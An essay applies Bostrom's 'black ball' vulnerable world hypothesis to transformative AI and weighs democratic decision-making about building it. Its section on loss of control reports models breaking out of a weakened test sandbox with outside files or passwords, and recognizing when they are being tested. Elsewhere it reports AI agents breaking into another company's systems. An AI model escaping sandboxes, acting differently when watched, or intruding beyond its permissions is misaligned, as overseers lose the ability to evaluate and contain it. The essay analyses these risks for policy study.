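# Democratic decisions about transformative AI and the risk of a "black ball" technology

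## The black ball hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if invention continues, humanity will one day acquire a capability that devastates civilization unless the world has by then become far better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, calls such an invention a "black ball" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He wrote about technology in general, but his argument bears on artificial intelligence because somebody has to decide whether to build a technology that might be a black ball, and nobody can reverse the invention afterwards.

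The name comes from Bostrom's metaphor of human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial. Gray balls, among which he counts nuclear weapons, do moderate harm or mix good with bad. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has drawn many white and gray balls but no black one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that people have been particularly careful in choosing what to invent. He uses "technology" broadly to include scientific ideas, organizational methods and ideologies as well as machines.

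### Easy nukes

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both difficult and expensive to make. That difficulty is an accident of physics that nobody chose. Bostrom imagines a world in which Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery.

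Szilard would want to keep this secret. But to stop his colleagues from publishing related work, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the knowledge. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Suppose he persuaded the President of the United States, and the government closed every university physics department. It could not explain the reason in public. The dismissed physicists would speculate about it, and some would guess right. Someone who thought the ban was a mistake might publish the secret on purpose. Spies would carry it abroad, and physicists there would discover it themselves anyway.

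The government could instead ban glass-making and seize batteries. Once a few cities had been destroyed, it would probably have the public support to try, but pieces of old glass would still lie everywhere. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, cities are abandoned, there is no electricity, informers and police raids enforce the rules, and people caught with the wrong materials are executed on the spot. In the pessimistic scenario, order breaks down and factions fight with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to assemble a bomb. If civilization then recovers, the knowledge of how to make one will have survived, or someone will rediscover it.

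### What the hypothesis claims

In its exact form, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That last phrase is Bostrom's label for the present world order, which has three features:

- *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* No state can watch its people and intervene so reliably that a small group finds it virtually impossible to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
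- *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
- *Diverse motivations.* Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

An event counts as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. For comparison, Bostrom notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, and that the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He wants the threshold to identify dangers bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic remedies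 he goes on to discuss. He sets it well below human extinction because a catastrophe that most people survive could be that bad.

A vulnerability can be temporary. In the easy-nukes story, it begins with Szilard's discovery and ends if people later find an affordable defence against nuclear explosions or lose the ability to cause them. So civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true, through better institutions and through luck in the time before those exist.

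### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes illustrate what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, terrorism would be a graver threat than it is now, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this case reaches the threshold. The threshold would be met if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release.

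In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then be relatively unharmed. Both sides would know this, so either might attack out of fear alone. He lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that might one day put states in this position.

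In a Type-2b vulnerability, the damage comes from a very large number of actors, each of whom does a little harm for an ordinary reason such as money or convenience. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, emissions from ordinary economic activity might have caused 15 or 20 degrees of warming, instead of the roughly 3 degrees in standard projections. No single emitter could have caused or prevented that much warming.

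Type-0 covers hidden accidents, such as a high-energy physics experiment that unexpectedly starts a process converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and so destroys the planet. Published analyses put the chance of this at practically nothing, but an analysis can contain an error, as the yield calculation for an American bomb test did in 1954. Bostrom counts a case as Type-0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they honestly misjudged the risk. If they saw the danger and proceeded because a rival might get there first, the case is Type-2a. Collective decisions may therefore not be enough to keep humanity safe, since better coordination removes the pressure to race but doesn't stop people from misjudging a risk together.

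### The apocalyptic residual in numbers

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and would not respond to deterrence. If the share is exactly one in a million, and the ability to use a technology is unrelated to the wish to destroy with it, then the expected number of attackers among N people with that ability is N divided by 1,000,000. The chance of at least one attacker is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

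| People able to use the technology | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 specialists | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | practically certain |

The expected death toll also depends on the technology's destructive power. A weapon that kills all 8 billion people and is available to 10,000 specialists gives 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million, expected deaths. A weapon that kills 10,000 people and is available to everybody gives 8,000 × 10,000, also 80 million. Giving 800,000 times as many people access to a technology therefore raises the expected toll as much as making it 800,000 times as deadly.

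The average death toll is the same in both cases, but the risks are very different. With the specialists, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing happens and a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. With the widely available weapon, the loss of about 1 per cent of humanity is close to certain, which is well short of Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. To reach that threshold in a population of 8 billion, 8,000 attackers would each have to kill 150,000 people on average. The estimate of one attacker per million people is a guess. Bostrom supports it by citing the variety of human character, from ideological hatred and revenge to mental illness and curiosity, but offers no measurement.

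### Giving up technology, or changing people

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing human motives so that the dangerous ones disappear, developing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two.

Giving up technology in general would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He finds selective restraint more sensible. Laser isotope separation, for example, could make uranium enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. His general principle is *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding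 up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other risks. The principle makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually be developed, because it matters whether a vaccine arrives before the engineered virus it protects against.

The simple urn has no place for such a policy, because the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. Bostrom therefore adds textures that give some hint of a ball's colour, elastic bands that tie some balls together, and many people who reach in at once, hoping for money and fame. He still thinks differential development has a limit. It buys time, but it does not solve a case in which protection stays much harder than destruction for a long period.

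Changing motives helps even less against Type-1 vulnerabilities. If one attacker is enough, halving the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 changes nothing. Bostrom guesses that halving it would cut the overall Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within several powers of ten, how many attackers a future technology would require. A short calculation gives the same figures, since halving covers about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, halving the residual averts devastation in about a tenth of cases when the scale spans three powers of ten, and in about a twentieth when it spans six.

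The prospects are somewhat better for Type-2a, where a change of attitude in a handful of governments could be enough. The ability to launch a safe first strike would cause little alarm if the states concerned felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. For Type-2b, Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income would tempt half of humanity into a slightly harmful act. Doubling people's resistance to temptation would then help only where the gain is between 1 and 2 per cent.

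### Policing and world governance

The paper is best known for its two remaining remedies. Against a Type-1 vulnerability, a state would need to monitor its citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones, and software interprets the recordings as they come in. When the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to an officer, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold names and faces until an investigation needs them, and other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom calls the device a "freedom tag" and confirms in a note that the Orwellian ring is intentional.

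Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about 140 dollars a person a year, the whole world could live under such surveillance for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that would be 1.12 trillion dollars a year. The 140-dollar figure is hypothetical, and Bostrom does not estimate what the system would cost to build today.

Domestic surveillance does little to reduce states' own temptation to use destructive technology, and it may make wars worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with firm control over taxes, conscription and propaganda. The remedy for Type-2a is global governance, meaning an authority that could, for instance, order all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and inspect those states as intrusively as necessary. Some dangers would require both remedies. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country that refused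 to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would put all the others at risk.

Bostrom openly says that the authority need not be democratic. As far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to grow so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. However, he asks for something narrower than general obedience. The policing need only suppress acts that an overwhelming majority rejects, and the global authority need only settle disputes in which failure would mean devastation.

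Bostrom also argues against waiting until a danger is obvious. The superpowers lived with the acknowledged threat of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. A biological discovery might leave far less time to respond. If a laboratory published a result and a blogger worked out how to misuse it, the first attack could follow within hours or days, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. One answer is to build the system early and keep most of it switched off. He concedes that this already carries a risk, because whoever gains control of the system can switch it on.

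He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be confident that it is false. He also doesn't judge whether the remedies are desirable on balance. The hypothesis gives a reason in their favour whose strength is roughly proportional to its probability, but other reasons may outweigh it. He suggests starting with smaller measures that would protect against only some black balls, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories and closer tracking of key equipment.

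### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018). He is sceptical that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage, a view common among technologists at the time. He had yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, poisons, germs, computer hacking or anything else. In an addition to the post, he quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are equally lethal per dollar spent, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

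This is a good argument against anyone who says that the danger is already growing. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothesis requires only one discovery. Easy nukes would have arrived without any earlier trend of rising danger. Hanson's other objection is harder to dismiss. Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for unfamiliar advantages of governance in extreme futures should look just as hard for unfamiliar drawbacks, and he doubts that anyone can weigh the remote catastrophes governance might prevent against those it might cause. Bostrom does warn readers not to take his silence on the objections as a claim that they are weak, but he leaves the search for unfamiliar drawbacks to others.

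### Will defences keep up?

Some critics expect advances in protective technology to provide the safety that Bostrom expects the state to provide. The most developed case is *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (Tabarrok, 2022), which argues that if every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, fast and broad progress is safer than slow progress. If an urn holds only a black ball and its antidote, a person who draws them one at a time gets the black ball first half the time, whereas two people who draw together get both at once. Faster progress also shortens the time between a dangerous invention and the defence against it. Vaccines, protective equipment or improvements to the human immune system could reduce the harm from an engineered pathogen without any monitoring of citizens.

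Tabarrok also doubts that governments can slow the right technologies. If regulators cannot tell black balls from white, or cannot target their controls precisely, they will also delay technologies that protect against black balls. Controls may even favor the worst users. For example, a ban on laser enrichment of uranium would stop General Electric and Hitachi, which want it for power stations, more readily than North Korea.

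Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared, objected that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it. An attacker may need to release a virus only once, in one place, while the defenders have to get the vaccine to everyone. Tabarrok answered that an antidote must be both powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger when the two appear together, so a virus costing five dollars per infection might call for a vaccine at one dollar a dose. That definition saves the premise, but the dispute is then about whether such antidotes exist.

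Bostrom accepts that protective technology can sometimes close a vulnerability, and his principle of differential development is meant to speed up that technology. But he replies to the optimists that nothing guarantees an adequate defence in each case, and that there may be none against nuclear weapons. A later research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), takes a similar view. It treats faster development of defences as a hope, but says that where deterrence does not apply, each offensive technology needs a separate defence, and that whether this could succeed in the long run is an open question. The optimists are right only if a defence against every black ball arrives in time, so a single exception would be enough for Bostrom's argument, though he cannot show that there is one.

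### The danger of tyranny

The oldest objection, in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), predates the paper. The post describes the totalitarian's dilemma. A regime lasts only if it manages its succession, but as long as free countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so the post identifies movement towards one as the great political danger. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people who suffer under a world government's policies would have nowhere else to go. Advanced AI may strengthen the worry, because according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the constitution of a global government without competitors could last for an extremely long time if AI helped to entrench it.

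Tabarrok makes the objection on Bostrom's own terms, without appealing to liberty. A global surveillance state would have to keep its power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent and block any invention that might upset the social order. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. Since states have killed their own subjects in enormous numbers, he concludes that such a state could well raise the risk of catastrophe. Even an honest one might do its job badly, just as almost every country pays farm subsidies although economists have long known they are wasteful.

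Several of the forum's readers objected that Bostrom analyses the Panopticon without recommending it. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was loose, but quoted the paper's summary, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Both sides read the text correctly, since Bostrom says such surveillance would be needed if this kind of black ball exists, but withholds judgement on the policy as a whole.

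He also anticipated much of the objection. He concedes that a captured world government could end political progress, because the regime might never permit an experiment that showed a better way. Bostrom has two replies. The first is that designers could build safeguards into the system, so that it runs only with the consent of several independent parties and releases only the information that a given decision requires. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests a similar safeguard, in which operators wipe the memories of AI monitors. His second reply is that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic, and so reduce the overall danger of tyranny. He gives no evidence that either would work, and he notes that others might copy the system and leave out the safeguards. His critics, in turn, have to say what they would do if a Type-1 black ball appeared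 without an antidote.

### Terms for a collective decision

Bostrom describes the powers a protective authority would need, but leaves open who should control it and who should judge in advance whether a technology looks like a black ball. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on society, good or bad, would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *Democratic deliberation* is collective decision-making in which people who count as equals weigh reasons and evidence before they decide, unlike a poll or a vote without prior discussion. One way to organize it is a *citizens' assembly*, a body of randomly selected residents who hear evidence, deliberate, and make recommendations or decisions. Selecting members by lot is called *sortition*. Organizers usually adjust the draw, for instance by age, sex and region, so that the group resembles the population.

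## How far AI fits the description

AI could be a black ball itself, or it could help people make one. AI models could enable many people to build weapons of mass destruction (a Type-1 vulnerability). A few companies or states could race ahead with a system that endangers everybody (Type-2a), or developers could lose control of a system they believed was safe (Type-0). The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show that AI already fits any of these definitions. But models are gaining relevant abilities quickly, and those abilities spread within months from the leading companies to anyone who can download a model.

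### Can AI help a novice make a virus?

The most direct evidence on Type-1 comes from a laboratory experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with the practical work of making a virus. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

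The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, though even this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

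So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but at the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, they therefore pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made people anything from somewhat less successful to more than twice as successful, but a much larger benefit is unlikely.

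A factor of 1.4 would change the overall danger only slightly. Suppose again that the number of attackers needed for devastation is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six powers of ten. Making each attacker 1.4 times as likely to succeed adds about 0.15 of a power of ten, which would cause devastation that would not otherwise happen in roughly 2.5 to 5 per cent of cases. At the top of the interval, the figure is 7 to 14 per cent. This calculation is crude because it applies a result about single laboratory tasks to an entire attack.

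The trial's result contrasts with results from written tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing protocols and on troubleshooting laboratory work. But beginners, unlike experts, often cannot spot a wrong answer or ask a better question. The models in the trial frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Handling cells without contaminating them may be easier to learn from a video than from text.

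The trial tested models from mid-2025, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they simplified some of the tasks. There seems to be no published similar trial with 2026 models.

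### What the developers concluded in 2026

Most of the evidence on newer models comes from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. They usually publish a system card with each major model, which reports their tests and their verdict on the risks. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, explains that a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training (such as an undergraduate science degree) make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapons and the rare expertise needed to design them.

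CB-1 is closer to a Type-1 vulnerability, since millions of people have science degrees. CB-2 involves far fewer people, but a new pathogen might be so destructive that a single team would be enough.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. The company called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It therefore released the model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, blocks many requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, followed in September. The company again concluded that the model did not reach CB-2 and released it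 in the same two forms.

By November the company had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2, but the margin is hard to judge. The system card describes a trial that gave teams 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task with the model's help. As the blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of the 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. The blogger agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic does not say what result would have changed it.

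The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed. It once described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, so a series of "not reached" verdicts is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

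OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the company's upper threshold, which requires a model to conduct cyber operations completely on its own, develop new methods of attack and adapt to stay inside a network. Each company defines its own levels, so these assessments do not show which model is more dangerous. They also do not show that cyberattacks with either model could reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

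These verdicts are largely self-assessments by the companies that sell the models. The companies choose most of the tests and decide what the results mean, though outsiders have some role. The British institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were among the outside groups that tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the September verdict on CB-2 and found that the newest automated test for that threshold dated from May.

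### From a few companies to everyone

A dangerous ability is not yet a Type-1 vulnerability if only a few supervised companies have it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Such supervision can fail. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an eleven-month gap in the company's biology safeguards.

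The number of users matters more than any plausible error in the trial's estimate. If Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual is right, a model that only 10,000 vetted specialists can use will probably never reach a potential attacker, while one with 10 million users almost certainly will.

The main route to such numbers is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change, and researchers can study it directly. But the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the release of a dangerous open-weight model a persistent and irreversible risk.

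The institute measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks and had it attack simulated computer networks. One network required 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a model that was almost seven months older. Safeguards barely interfered with the open-weight models, which were also cheap to run. One attempt on a network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

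Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap on that index was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives a later figure for cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
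|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are rough. Interconnects, a publication about AI research, points out that Epoch's index relies on simple, standardized test conditions, while developers train their models to work inside more complex software. The figures also do not show the lag steadily narrowing, since the general lag grew slightly and the two cybersecurity measurements from 2026 use different tests. The lag can stay constant only if the companies behind open-weight models keep publishing them.

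If the lag holds, there is little time to prepare. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cybersecurity that the British institute had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match them between August and November. The institute says its results cannot predict this. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, still far behind the leading American models. The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

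Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag for biological weapons, and the institute warns against applying its cybersecurity figures to other fields. If the same lag applied, an open-weight model with the abilities of Mythos 5 would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. The surveillance system that Bostrom considers as a defence would take years to build.

### A race that endangers everyone

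A Type-2a catastrophe can happen even if nobody wants it. Bostrom illustrates this with an imagined version of the American atomic bomb project, in which careful calculations leave a 1 per cent chance that the first test will ignite the atmosphere. Ten more years of study would settle the question, and the project's leaders would want everyone to wait. But they would fear that Germany might not, and they might run the test because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb seemed worse than a 1 per cent risk to the world.

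For AI, the equivalent of the test is training or releasing a very powerful model. The developer that goes first gains money or military power, but an accident could harm everyone. If only one developer waits, a less careful rival may go first.

AI fits this type if developers believe the risk is real, would slow down if others did, and continue mainly because the others do. There is some evidence for this. In June, Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up rivals whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards, and it made Fable 5 detect requests for help with building competing models. The leads are also short. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the gap between the leading American companies at a few months and the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. Amodei gave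 these figures to explain why a six-week delay was a substantial sacrifice. The delay itself, though, shows that competition does not completely determine what companies do.

Statements by executives are weak evidence, however, since a company that warns of a race may also benefit from rules that slow its competitors. A bigger gap in the argument is that no experiment has measured the chance that powerful AI will cause a catastrophe. If that chance is negligible, the race is ordinary competition.

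AI may also make a lead more valuable by speeding up AI research. In a report that thezvi discusses, METR estimates that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, with a range from 1.6 to 2.3. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed to investors that it had met its own threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. It added that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

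Type-2b would apply if a great many companies and users each handed slightly more work and judgement to AI, for ordinary reasons such as saving money, and the combined effect was disastrous. This danger is harder to examine because a system card for a single model would contain little evidence of it.

### Losing control without warning

The Type-0 danger is that a model is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that nobody discovers this until it is too late. But Type-0 covers only honest misjudgements, and AI companies already discuss loss of control in public. A disaster might therefore fit Type-2a better, with developers who saw the danger but kept going because of competition.

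Anthropic assessed the risk from misalignment as very low for Mythos 5 in June and low for Mythos 5.2 in November. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the full argument. The company argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from the forms of misalignment it considers more likely. It says the argument could fail if the models are better at acting in secret than it believes, if their behaviour changes suddenly as they grow, or if they recognize tests more often than anyone has noticed.

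The last possibility makes good test results hard to interpret. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

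Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model can recognize the test. Suppose a safe model passes 99 per cent of the time, and a dangerous model that cannot recognize the test passes 10 per cent of the time. Passing then makes the odds that the model is safe about ten times higher. If the dangerous model recognizes the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, passing raises the odds by a factor of only 1.1.

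Better evidence would come from observing models when they have no sign of a test, or from examining their internal workings. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 and found that when the model took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, this activity indicated that it recognized them as wrong. This is concerning, but it is far from evidence of a hidden plan against humanity. The absence of a catastrophe so far would not settle the matter either, because a Type-0 danger shows no harm before the catastrophe occurs.

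### A gray ball, or a defensive tool?

AI may turn out to be a gray ball, harmful in some uses but survivable and beneficial overall. Supporters of this view can point to cybersecurity, where the ability to find flaws helps attackers but also lets owners repair their systems first. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of the 1,829 known software flaws in one test. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive Claude models to search its code for bugs, and one of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". If this continues, defenders could eventually have the advantage.

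Supporters of open-weight models think defenders need those models too. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, says that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

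Firefox also provides evidence for the critic. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks after Mozilla published the repaired code but before it sent users the update. The attacks worked against six releases of the browser and cost about 1,000 dollars each. As with Tabarrok's antidotes, a defence can exist without reaching everyone in time. This problem is harder in biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

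Success in cybersecurity is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is a black ball in biology, or about loss of control. Judging the biological danger requires knowing how much 2026 models help people in a real laboratory, how soon open-weight models will offer the same help, and how many people would use it to kill. Researchers could measure the first two, but the estimate for the third is still Bostrom's guess of about one person in a million.

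Even the measurable parts go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had matched o3, one of the strongest models available when the trial began, on Epoch AI's index of general ability. In April its successor matched GPT-5, which participants had used in the trial's final weeks.

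## Arguments for and against deciding together before building

Nobody can yet say whether a particular AI system would be a black ball, so whoever builds it has to decide without knowing. Developers currently make most of these decisions themselves, within the limits governments set. The four main arguments for involving many more people before anyone builds such a system concern consent, the errors of people who act alone, the knowledge of outsiders, and the difficulty of withdrawing a technology once it is in use. Opponents answer that delay causes deaths, that majorities can be mistaken or unjust, that less careful rivals would take the lead, and that nobody can stop the technology anyway.

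Both sides often confuse three questions: whether to build a system at all, when to build or release it, and under what conditions. A permanent ban settles the first question, a pause changes only the timing, and a rule that a model must pass certain safety tests sets a condition. Someone can reject a ban and still want the public to help choose the tests. If superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) is inevitable, a permanent ban would be futile, but a safety test might still save lives.

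### Consent

The argument from consent has two premises:

1. People who bear a serious risk of death from someone else's project should have a say in whether it goes ahead.
2. A possible black ball puts everyone at such a risk, including people who have nothing to do with its developer.

It follows that everyone should have a say in whether a developer may build transformative AI. Cooper (2023) makes a similar case about large language models in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*. Cooper argues that a small group of developers cannot speak for whole societies, and that OpenAI's workforce could never be as diverse as the populations that use ChatGPT. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it asked users to report harmful answers, but they could only rate a single answer or suggest a better one. They could not discuss with each other where anyone should use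 the system.

The first premise is too strong if "a say" means individual permission. Drivers put pedestrians at slight risk without asking each of them. If every project needed the agreement of 8 billion people, one refusal would stop it. A decision not to build also exposes people to risks they never agreed to, such as diseases that the technology might have cured. The premise is more plausible if "a say" means a part in a fair collective decision, as with traffic laws. The argument then supports making the decision together, but doesn't establish what the decision should be.

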